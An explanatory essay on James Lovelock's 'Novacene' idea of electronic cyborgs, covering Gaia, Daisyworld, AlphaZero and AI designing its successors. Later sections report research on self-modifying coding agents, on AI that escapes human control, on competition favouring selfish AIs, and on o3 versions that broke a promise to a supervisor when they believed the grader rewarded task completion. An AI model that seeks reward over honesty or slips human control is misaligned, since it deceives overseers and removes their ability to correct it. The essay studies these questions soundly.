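# James Lovelock's idea of cyborgs as electronic successors to humanity

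## Lovelock's ideas about electronic life before 2019

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British chemist and inventor who worked for most of his career as an independent scientist. He designed instruments for detecting traces of chemicals in air, including the electron capture detector of 1957. In the 1970s he proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, Lovelock predicted that a new kind of being would develop from artificial intelligence and take over from humans as the leading intelligence on the planet. He called these beings cyborgs, though he meant wholly electronic creatures, not people with machine parts.

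Lovelock had been writing about electronic life since at least *The Ages of Gaia* (1988). His interest in it came from his account of how a planet stays alive.

### The Gaia hypothesis and Daisyworld

From 1961 Lovelock worked with NASA, whose scientists wanted to know how to look for life on Mars. He argued that they could use telescopes on Earth, because life leaves a planet's air in a chemically unstable state. In Earth's air, for example, oxygen and methane react with each other in sunlight, and methane lasts no more than about eleven years (Lovelock, 2014, *A Rough Ride to the Future*). Yet both gases persist, so something must keep replacing them, and living organisms do this.

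Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis held that life had altered the air and the climate in ways that kept conditions tolerable. He put the rise in the Sun's output at 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years, and thought this would otherwise have heated the surface to 50°C and sterilised it. The novelist William Golding suggested naming the idea after Gaia, the Greek goddess of the Earth. The American biologist Lynn Margulis became its other main developer.

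Many biologists disliked the Gaia hypothesis because they could not see how bacteria and plants would manage a planet's temperature without foresight or planning. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins made this criticism in the early 1980s, and Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) trace the Daisyworld model to it in *Daisyworld*, their review of the research that followed. Lovelock wrote the first version as a computer program in 1981, and Watson and Lovelock (1983) set out the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*.

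Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two kinds of plant. Bare ground reflects half the sunlight that falls on it, white daisies reflect three-quarters and black daisies a quarter. A patch of black daisies is therefore warmer than its surroundings and a patch of white daisies cooler. Both kinds grow by the same rule:

growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

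Here T is the local temperature in degrees Celsius. Growth peaks at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C. Daisies die at a fixed rate, and new ones need bare ground.

Suppose the planet's sun brightens slowly. At first the planet is too cold for anything to grow. Black daisies are the first to take hold because they are warmer than the ground around them, and as they spread they darken the planet and warm it, which helps them spread further. As the sun gets stronger, the black patches become too hot to do well, and white daisies, which stay cooler, take over more of the ground. They reflect more sunlight and limit the warming.

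While both black and white daisies survive, they must grow at the same rate, since each kind has to replace its dead from the same supply of bare ground. The growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5°C, so the black patches must be as far above that temperature as the white patches are below it. With the paper's values, the black patches stay at 27.5°C and the white patches at 17.5°C, however bright the sun. The planet's average temperature falls a little as the sun brightens, because the share of white daisies rises. The daisies produce these effects without any aim, simply by growing better or worse in their local conditions.

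Watson and Lovelock then tried to make this regulation fail by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies now cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones alone still held the temperature steadier than a lifeless planet could. Because the growth curve has a peak, the temperature eventually reaches a region where more daisies mean slower growth, whichever way life pushes it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) later found that random mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which the daisies regulate temperature.

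This shows that regulation is possible without a planner. Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling Earth. The warning matters because in Daisyworld the trait that helps an individual daisy also happens to stabilise the planet. The evolutionary biologist William Hamilton pressed Lovelock on this point in a 1995 letter, which Lovelock printed at the back of his 2014 book. Hamilton's counterexample was a microbe on the sea floor that benefits from getting rid of a waste product, even though the waste destabilises the whole world.

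### Cybernetics, goals and the word "cyborg"

Lovelock took much of his reasoning from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is the feedback loop. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. Similarly, a cat shivers when it gets cold, which warms it up. In cybernetics, both count as the same kind of system because their loops have the same form, whatever they are made of.

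In a London Review of Books essay on *Novacene*, the writer Meehan Crist finds that cybernetics deeply influenced Lovelock's thinking. He also had a formal tie to the field; Lovelock and Watson (1982) gave his address as the Department of Cybernetics at the University of Reading. In cybernetic terms, a planet can be a self-regulating system, like a thermostat or a cat. This view also left room for electronic life, because if the feedback loop matters and the material does not, Gaia need not be limited to carbon-based life, a conclusion Lovelock himself drew in 2014.

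Lovelock also took from cybernetics the idea that a system can have a goal without having intentions. He often wrote that Gaia's goal is to keep Earth habitable, by which he meant only that the system reliably tends towards that state. His example was a spinning top, which rights itself after a push.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing the 2014 book in the London Review of Books in February 2015, thought that this did not address the main difficulty. He accepted that living things shape the air and the climate, and that some of the resulting feedbacks help life to continue. But he argued that those feedbacks are by-products. A species acquires a trait because it helps its members reproduce, whether its effect on the planet is good or bad. A new chemical that helped one species could therefore become common even if that would doom all life.

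Natural selection has improved animals' ability to stay alive, so a biologist who finds one self-maintaining mechanism in an animal expects to find more. Earth does not belong to a population of reproducing planets, and no comparable process has shaped it, so finding one helpful feedback gives no reason to expect another. Godfrey-Smith added that oxygen, which Lovelock treated as closely regulated, seems to have risen to between 27 and 35 per cent of the air in the Carboniferous period and fallen to 15 per cent in the Triassic.

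The spinning top is a good answer to the charge of mysticism but a poor one to Godfrey-Smith's complaint about prediction, because a top's recovery from one push is no reason to think it will recover from a new kind of disturbance. Andrew Watson, Lovelock's partner on Daisyworld, came to doubt that any living planet must regulate its climate. As Crist reports in the London Review of Books, Watson suggested instead that complex life could not have evolved on Earth unless the climate had stayed stable for a very long time. That would explain Earth's past stability but give no reason to expect it to continue.

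The word "cyborg" comes from cybernetics too. In 1960 Manfred Clynes, a designer of physiological instruments at Rockland State Hospital in New York, and his colleague Nathan Kline joined "cybernetic" to "organism" to name a human with the enhancements needed to survive in space. Drugs and devices would work with the body as one self-regulating system, without the astronaut having to think about it. Later writers used the word more broadly, for any being with both living and machine parts, and on some definitions a patient with a pacemaker qualifies. What Lovelock described in 2014 was closer to this usual meaning than his cyborgs of 2019, which have no flesh.

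### Accelerated evolution and a hotter Earth

*A Rough Ride to the Future* treats 1712 as a turning point. In that year, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped flood water out of a coal mine. The engine burned coal and made more coal accessible, so each engine helped to fuel the next. Lovelock dated the Anthropocene, the age of large human effects on the planet, from that machine. He also thought it started a second kind of evolution, which works through invention and runs alongside natural selection. People make a device to meet a need, keep the versions that work best and build more of them. He called this accelerated evolution and estimated that it was about a million times as fast as natural selection.

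Lovelock based the figure on a comparison of the time from the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to the modern airliner with the time gulls and swallows took to evolve from feathered, lizard-like ancestors. The ratio is roughly a million, since the aircraft took a century and the birds somewhat over a hundred million years. This is only one example, however, and Lovelock conceded that it was unfair to the birds, which had evolved only as fast as they needed to.

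His arithmetic on computers is less reliable. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Lovelock wrote that nearly fifty years of this implied a thousand-trillion-fold improvement, but twenty-five doublings give about 34 million. Elsewhere in the book he put the increase since 1970 at 100 million times, which is much closer. He also doubted that performance kept up with the number of components, and guessed that it rose only as the fourth root of that number.

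Lovelock also thought the acceleration would probably stop or change pace within the century, most likely because energy would become more expensive. Schroeder (2015) made a different criticism in *Bleak Visions, Blind Spots*, arguing that Lovelock was fascinated by the evolution of technology but assumed that human behaviour and institutions stay fixed.

Lovelock welcomed the prospect of electronic life because the Sun is growing hotter. In 1981, he and the ocean scientist Michael Whitfield had argued that Earth would be too hot for present forms of life in about 100 million years. If Earth cools itself by removing carbon dioxide from the air, by then it would have to remove all of it to maintain today's temperatures. Later work by James Kasting and colleagues extended this limit to perhaps 500 million years. Almost all organic life fails above 50°C. Some microbes live in boiling springs,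 but Lovelock doubted that they could ever regulate a planet's climate. Electronic life based on silicon semiconductors might function well above 100°C, and a later version made of graphene or diamond might function at even higher temperatures. He thought that electronic life might give Gaia as much as another billion years.

Lovelock imagined something like an ecosystem of machines, in which silicon leaves turned sunlight into electricity and electronic herbivores fed on the stored power and recycled the plants. As a chemist, he thought the silicon life of science fiction was implausible, because silicon's chemistry is far less flexible than carbon's. By 2019 he had changed his mind about the heat and held that cyborgs would need a cool planet.

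The book moves rather freely between this distant future and the present. The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* complained that Lovelock tells readers in one place to relax about climate change, since a hotter world suits electronic life, and in another to worry. The complaint is fair, because the Sun's brightening is irrelevant to decisions about warming in this century. On Lovelock's own numbers, it will not force a change to electronic life for 100 million years.

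Godfrey-Smith's objection also applies here, but only to part of the argument. Humans could build electronic life for their own reasons, whether or not Earth regulates itself. But Lovelock also expected the new life to keep the planet's climate and chemistry stable, as he believed organic life had done. If Gaia's effects are only by-products of what organisms do, he had no grounds for expecting this unless the new beings deliberately made it their own goal.

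### Merging with machines

Lovelock hoped that organic and electronic life would combine, and he took his model from Margulis's work on endosymbiosis. She argued that complex cells arose when one cell swallowed a bacterium and failed to digest it. The bacterium went on living inside its host, and its descendants became mitochondria, the structures that power animal and plant cells. Some of these cells later took in a photosynthetic bacterium, whose descendants became the chloroplasts of plants. The Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowski had proposed the idea in 1910, Margulis made a much more detailed case for it in 1967, and genetic evidence later confirmed the main events.

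Lovelock saw a union of humans and machines as a peaceful alternative to a struggle between them over space and resources. He believed that this union had already begun. In 1958 the Swedish surgeon Åke Senning implanted a pacemaker in Arne Larsson, and by 2014 Lovelock had one himself, with a transmitter and receiver so that a technician could adjust it without surgery. He had some misgivings about where this led, and pitied the future person whose body would be connected to a social network.

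The comparison does not hold for inheritance, because a pacemaker does not pass to the patient's children. When a cell divides, its mitochondria go to both daughter cells, which is how the partnership became a new form of life. Lovelock saw the problem and wrote that a merged form would need a great deal of tinkering with the DNA of eggs and sperm to breed true. He was nearly certain that people could not take even the first steps of such a project by conscious planning. Until someone solves that problem, a person with implants is a cyborg in Clynes and Kline's sense but still an ordinary member of the human species.

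Lovelock later gave up the idea that humans and AI would merge. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, a Discover interview about *Novacene*, he defended the view that they would follow separate paths, and traced that view, too, to his work with Margulis.

### Earlier predictions of machine succession

Well before 2014, other writers had predicted that machines would overtake people. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual task could design a better machine than humans could, because designing machines is an intellectual task. The better machine could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's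 offspring, which would inherit its culture but not its genes and eventually outgrow it.

Both ideas resemble parts of *Novacene*, but neither man appears in the index or reading list of Lovelock's 2014 book. Lovelock did credit Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence substantially exceeds human intelligence, and he acknowledged that their work on the rapid evolution of computers came before his own. He drew on Olaf Stapledon's novels, which he had read in the 1930s, for the idea that Earth might one day become conscious through humanity's descendants.

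Lovelock was sceptical of Vinge and Kurzweil's suggestion that the singularity might arrive in as little as twenty to forty years. He replied that the computers of 2014 were purely rational devices that worked through their programs one step at a time, and that it was intuition and invention that changed the world. He saw little to fear until machines could invent. Yet in his opening chapter he had already noted that people still choose which of their artefacts to copy and improve, and had asked how long it would be before the artefacts became faster and more efficient than their makers and began "to select themselves".

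## What Lovelock meant by cyborgs and how they would design their successors

In *Novacene*, Lovelock defined a cyborg as an organism "as self-sufficient as one of us" but made of engineered materials. The definition appears in an extract from the book in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019). Lovelock set no limit on size, so a cyborg might be as small as a microbe or as large as an elephant. He credited the definition to Clynes and Kline, although they had meant a human with added devices. He kept the term to stress that the new beings would come out of Darwinian evolution, as humans did.

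To be self-sufficient, an electronic being would have to find its own energy, repair itself and make its own replacements, and no AI system of 2019 could do this. Yet Lovelock wrote in the same extract that humanity's "new children" are already here. His examples ranged from thermostats and mobile phones to AlphaZero, a game-playing program. A thermostat qualifies if the criterion is self-regulation, as in cybernetics, but it depends on people for everything else. Lovelock seems to have had in mind both a finished being and the devices that might lead to it, which would explain why he wrote that the Novacene had already begun and also that a new form of life would probably emerge later.

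His descriptions of cyborgs also varied. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), adapted from the book, describes them as "inorganic beings". In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interview from just before his hundredth birthday, he called them "biological entities" that would no longer use neurons, because neurons are slow. By "biological" he may have meant only that they would be alive and would evolve. But he also spoke of people producing a more efficient communication system "for our brains", which seems to describe modified humans more than descendants of AlphaZero.

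Lovelock told Discover that he rejected the merger of humans and AI that Kurzweil expects because he thought of cyborgs as another kingdom of life. He said that endosymbiosis had produced animals and plants, which then evolved separately and turned out very different. But endosymbiosis is itself a kind of merger, and in 2014 Lovelock had used it as the model for a union of humans and machines, so the analogy gives no particular reason to expect separate evolution rather than a merger.

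Corey Powell, who interviewed Lovelock for Discover, asked whether cyborgs could exist entirely inside computers. Lovelock agreed that they could and said he had chosen one form to write about. The form would affect how cyborgs reproduce, because a program can copy itself quickly onto any suitable computer, whereas a being with a body needs materials, energy and some kind of factory for every descendant. But a program needs hardware that someone has to build and maintain, so software alone would not meet Lovelock's definition of a self-sufficient organism.

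Lovelock made several guesses about what cyborgs would look like, including spheres, points on a network and floating, perhaps transparent entities, but these guesses matter little. He disliked the word "machine" for them. In *Novacene*, a review essay named after Lovelock's book, Krzanowski (2021) nonetheless described them as "mechanical systems" that replicate and improve themselves. Most of Lovelock's statements fit an electronic being that descends from AI and lives apart from humans, and his argument about self-design concerns such a being.

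### How the book came about

In a 2019 newspaper profile, Appleyard described Lovelock as an old friend whom he had helped finish the book. Lovelock told Discover that he wrote it partly because his family needed the money and partly because he wondered where the idea of a self-regulating planet would lead.

Reviewing *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, Crist found it maddening that a book with so many strong claims about science and technology had no citations. She compared it to a patchwork transcription of conversations and occasional rants, and considered its story speculation because Lovelock so often wrote "maybe" and "perhaps".

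Lovelock expected that, as long as Moore's law held, big steps in AI would take a few years, then a few months and finally a few seconds. Crist objected that the growth in the number of transistors per chip had begun to slow. Even if it hadn't, Moore's law would not produce this acceleration by itself, because its doubling time is fixed. Something else would have to speed up development, such as machines that improve themselves. Lovelock's main evidence that machines could do this was AlphaZero.

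### AlphaZero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional player of the board game Go. It had learned partly from human input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without examples of human play.

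AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. The search uses these to explore likely continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

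loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting results. The second falls as its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. The adjusted network plays the next games, so the program's opponent improves with it.

AlphaZero started from random parameters and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It passed the shogi program Elmo in under two hours and an earlier version of AlphaGo in eight. Training was this fast partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. Once fully trained, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

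AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Lovelock concluded that AlphaZero relied on a kind of intuition rather than brute force. This is a reasonable description. Silver and colleagues also thought its approach was arguably more "human-like", because the network directs the search towards the most promising moves. However, AlphaZero still examined far more positions than any person could.

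Lovelock's claim about autonomy is much weaker. He wrote that AlphaZero used no human input and came close to "absolute autonomy" from its makers. But DeepMind's researchers gave it the exact rules, which it used to work out the consequences of each move. They also chose a network suited to a board's grid, wrote the training method and trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero learned good parameter values within this design, but it could not change the design or switch to another game.

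AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, came slightly closer to choosing a successor. After each round of training, the new version played the best previous version and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent of the games. But people had set that rule, and they dropped it for AlphaZero, which continually updates a single network.

AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a program can surpass people without studying them, at least where the rules are exact and every game ends in a clear result. There is no similarly clear way to score the design of a better mind.

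Lovelock also argued that modern devices already design themselves to a significant extent, because no artisan could make a phone's processor by hand. Here he confused making with designing. Engineers need software and automated factories to produce a chip, but the chip plays no part in its own design.

### Intentional selection

Lovelock expected cyborgs to go well beyond AlphaZero. They would improve and replicate themselves, correct errors as soon as they found them, and replace natural selection with a much faster "intentional selection". He gave it only a few sentences, but the process would have to go roughly as follows:

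1. A cyborg copies itself.
2. It checks the copy for errors.
3. It corrects them at once, without waiting for faulty copies to fail.
4. It chooses which improvements to build into the next design.

Under natural selection, by contrast, a genetic change spreads or disappears over many generations without anyone inspecting the offspring, depending on how many descendants its carriers leave.

However, living things already correct copying errors. Boudry and Friederich (2025) note in *The Selfish Machine?* that the machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in every 100,000 units, and that proofreading and repair reduce this at least a hundredfold. The fourth step, in which the cyborg chooses its improvements, would be new and is also the hardest. A cyborg can find a copying error by comparing the copy with the original, but to recognise an improvement it needs a test of what counts as better,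 and Lovelock did not explain where that test would come from.

### Whether natural selection would continue

Lovelock said natural selection would continue rather than be replaced. "Overarching the whole thing is natural selection," he told Appleyard, calling it unavoidable and the driving force. He told BBC Science Focus that the organism that leaves the most offspring succeeds, and that he expected the same to be true of cyborgs.

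The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has made the most detailed case that natural selection would still apply to AIs that design their successors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or accidental mutations. Hendrycks pointed out that resemblance persists even when AI agents design "similar but better agents". He also gave the example of web browsers, which engineers improve on purpose while users decide which ones survive.

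An equation that George Price published in 1970, which Hendrycks also cites, shows how design and selection can operate together:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's score on some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between an individual's score and the average score of its successors. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change between parent and successor, which may be accidental or deliberate.

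Suppose there are only two cyborgs and their caution can be scored. One scores 10 and builds one successor, while the other scores 6 and builds three. Both make their successors half a point more cautious than themselves. Design adds 0.5 to the average, but selection subtracts 1 because the less cautious cyborg builds more successors. Average caution therefore falls from 8 to 7.5, even though both cyborgs wanted it to rise.

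Both of Lovelock's ideas can hold, then, as long as intentional selection works alongside natural selection and does not replace it.

Hendrycks also argued that competition would favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever their intentions. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the less constrained agent will tend to do better and people will copy it more. He conceded that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

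Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI must therefore become selfish. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, the critic of Lovelock's 2014 book, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many docile dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI systems as domesticated in this sense, because people control which ones get copied and released. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality.

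They also argue that an AI that escaped human control and improved itself would probably plan its own evolution, and would have no reason to leave it to a blind process. This is close to Lovelock's intentional selection. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry repeated that Darwinian selection can produce selfish creatures in computers as it does in nature, so he disagrees with Hendrycks mainly about whether the selection of AI would be blind.

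Boudry and Friederich's reply works well for a single self-improving system, or for a group that agrees on a plan. It works less well for the whole kingdom of cyborgs that Lovelock imagined, because each cyborg could control its own successors without controlling how many the others made. A dog breeder decides which dogs in the kennel reproduce, but a cyborg might not have that power over its rivals. They observe that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition between companies, but they credit this to customers, regulators and liability laws, and Lovelock described nothing comparable among cyborgs.

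One of their other points does weaken the progeny rule. AI developers copy improvements from one another, which tangles lines of descent and leaves natural selection less to act on. If a cyborg could install a rival's best feature in itself, that feature could spread without any cyborg leaving progeny.

### How far AI designs AI today

Some systems now carry out parts of Lovelock's process. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

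The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own performance logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

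After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had developed better editing tools and a method of making several attempts and selecting the best. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that makes the modifications fixed, progress soon slowed, so allowing that agent to improve as well did help.

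The archive also mattered. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat all their predecessors. A variant of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse. Lovelock assumed that cyborgs would gain by correcting errors as soon as they found them, but doing so strictly could eliminate designs that later prove useful.

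The agent could redesign itself only within narrow limits. The language model that powered the changes, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the agent improved its tools and methods but not its underlying intelligence. In Lovelock's terms, the agent proposed the improvements, but people determined what counted as better by choosing the tests. The agent also could not alter the rules for picking parents or keeping the archive.

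Other projects have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of all an agent's descendants. This is a little like Lovelock's progeny rule, except that the descendants' quality matters, not just their number.

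The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared within six years of Lovelock's book, came much closer to what he predicted than AlphaZero did, because it could change part of its own design. But Zhang and colleagues ran it in an isolated computing environment and recorded every change, so people could still undo or reject the result, which they could not do under intentional selection as Lovelock described it.

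### Traits that designers did not choose

Even when people control the process, they do not choose every result. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

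Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

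| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. OpenAI did not intend this trait, which grew stronger during training. Such training may not generally produce it, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

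Teun van der Weij and colleagues are trying to explain when such traits spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They argue that these measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to the same question and tracks traits that are selected even though the reward does not target them.

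Lovelock's cyborgs could run into this problem when they designed their successors. They could correct only the errors they found, and their tests would not let them tell a successor that shared their aims from one that had merely learned to pass those tests.

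## How fast cyborgs would think, and the comparison with plants

Lovelock expected cyborgs to change quickly because they would think quickly. He told Appleyard that AlphaZero and programs like it "won't stay constant because they're so fast". In the extract from *Novacene* that Peter Fisk reposted, he wrote that cyborgs could in theory think a million times faster than humans, but he thought such a large gain improbable and estimated about 10,000 times in practice. He also held that humans think and act about 10,000 times faster than plants, and concluded that cyborgs would see people much as people see plants.

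### Where the figures come from

The millionfold figure compares the electrical connections of cyborgs with human synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, according to Adrian Skelton in *Book Review*. Signal speeds also differ by a factor of about a million. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in electronic devices travel at around 100 million metres per second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). In a typical copper cable the speed is nearer 200 million metres per second, which makes the ratio two million.

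The 10,000-fold figure is harder to explain. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that signals travel about 10,000 times slower along neurons than along copper wire, and that cyborgs would think and act roughly 10,000 times faster than people. But nerve signals would have to travel at 20 kilometres per second for the ratio to be that small. He seems to have applied his practical estimate to the physical comparison that supports his theoretical one. The extract does not explain why cyborgs would lose 99 per cent of their theoretical advantage in practice, so the 10,000 looks like a rough guess.

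His examples do not all use the same ratio either:

| Example | Time for humans or other organic life | Lovelock's figure for cyborgs | Figure at a ratio of 10,000 | Ratio that his figure implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming aware of the world in infancy | About a year | About an hour | 53 minutes | About 10,000 |
| How long a flight to Australia feels | About 24 hours | About 3,000 years | 27 years | About a million |
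| A cell's response to a change in light | About a second | A femtosecond | A ten-thousandth of a second | A thousand million million |

Lovelock clearly made a mistake in his flight example. He wrote that the journey would be 10,000 times more boring for a cyborg, but gave a duration that fits the millionfold ratio. It is also doubtful that a cyborg would be bored, since it could presumably pause itself until it landed.

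The claim about light comes from the Nautilus adaptation, where Lovelock called a femtosecond response "a million million times faster" than that of a single cell. The ratio would actually be a thousand times larger. A femtosecond is also too short to detect a change in brightness, because visible light takes roughly two femtoseconds to complete one wave and a cyborg would have to notice the change before a single wave had passed.

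Lovelock also told Discover that time would stretch for cyborgs, so the years left before the Sun overheats Earth would seem an eternity to them. If they thought 10,000 times faster than humans, 100 million years would feel like a trillion.

### Why signal speed is not thinking speed

A thought takes many steps, and a signal's journey is only part of each one. As a rough formula:

time for a thought = number of successive steps × (travel time + processing time)

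Processing time is the time a neuron needs to fire or a chip needs to carry out an instruction. A cyborg that needed far more steps than a brain for the same thought would lose some or all of the advantage of faster wires. Energy is another constraint. Only about 20 per cent of a computer's power is used for computing and the rest for moving data, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems*. Heat has also kept the clock speeds of processors at a few billion cycles per second since the mid-2000s.

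The speed of signals in wires can have little effect on how fast a language model writes. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the computer has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Suppose the parameters in use fill 100 gigabytes and the chips can read 10 terabytes per second. Each reading then takes a hundredth of a second, so a model that writes one token per reading cannot exceed 100 tokens per second. A signal crosses ten centimetres of copper wire in about half a nanosecond, so each reading takes about 20 million times as long.

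Large commercial models commonly generate 100 tokens per second. That is about 75 words per second, or 30 times the speed of someone talking at 150 words per minute. Some specialised chips run models more than ten times faster, which is still only hundreds of times the speed of speech. To write 10,000 times faster than a person talks, a model would need to generate about 33,000 tokens per second.

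The ratio is higher for reading, because a model can process many words at once. A model that reads a 100,000-word book in ten seconds is 2,400 times faster than a person reading 250 words per minute. But a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question that a person could answer at a glance. Present AI therefore has no single speed ratio to humans, and there is no obvious reason why cyborgs would have one.

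Slow nerves are only part of the reason human behaviour is slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses gather about a billion. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts, but how hard the key is pressed does not, because it doesn't change the text.

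Someone who types 120 words per minute produces about ten characters per second. Context makes most letters easy to guess, so English text carries only about one bit per character. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. By the same measure, a language model that writes 75 words per second produces about 375 bits per second, nearly 40 times as much.

Zheng and Meister's two figures differ by a factor of 100 million, yet the same kind of nerve cell carries the information in both cases. The bottleneck must therefore lie mainly in how the brain selects and uses information. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concludes that a brain linked directly to a computer would still communicate at 10 bits per second. This counts against Lovelock's hint that people might upgrade their own brains, but a wholly electronic being need not have the same bottleneck.

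Zheng and Meister also think people live at this pace because their surroundings usually change slowly enough to allow it. Even 10 bits per second is more than people need most of the time. A cyborg in the same surroundings would seldom gain much from deciding 10,000 times faster, unless it had to compete with other cyborgs.

### Waiting for the physical world

Lovelock accepted that cyborgs could move no faster than people, because the same physical limits would apply to them. This is hard to reconcile with his statements that they would think and act 10,000 times faster. Their speed of movement would also limit how quickly they could learn. For instance, a being that relied on touch alone would have to walk to each object, so its walking speed would limit how quickly it could gather information.

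The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967, and his argument leads to a simple formula:

overall gain in speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a task's original time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the original time and becomes 10,000 times faster, the whole task goes just under ten times faster. If thinking takes up half the time, the same speedup makes the task less than twice as fast.

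Under intentional selection, cyborgs with bodies could quickly design their successors, but they would still have to build them and wait to find out whether the design lasted.

### One fast mind or many copies

Mathematics involves very little waiting of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

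Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. One mind running 10,000 times faster than a single agent would also have done 100 years of work in 88 hours, so someone waiting for the proof would have seen no difference.

A single fast mind could spend the whole century on one line of reasoning, with each step building on the last. Ten thousand agents would have to divide the problem and share their findings, and some problems are hard to divide.

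People would seem as slow as plants only to a single mind that was thousands of times faster than theirs. An agent that writes 30 times faster than a person talks does not become any faster when 9,999 others work in parallel with it. Companies can therefore already get AI to do a century of work in a few days without any one AI having the speed Lovelock described.

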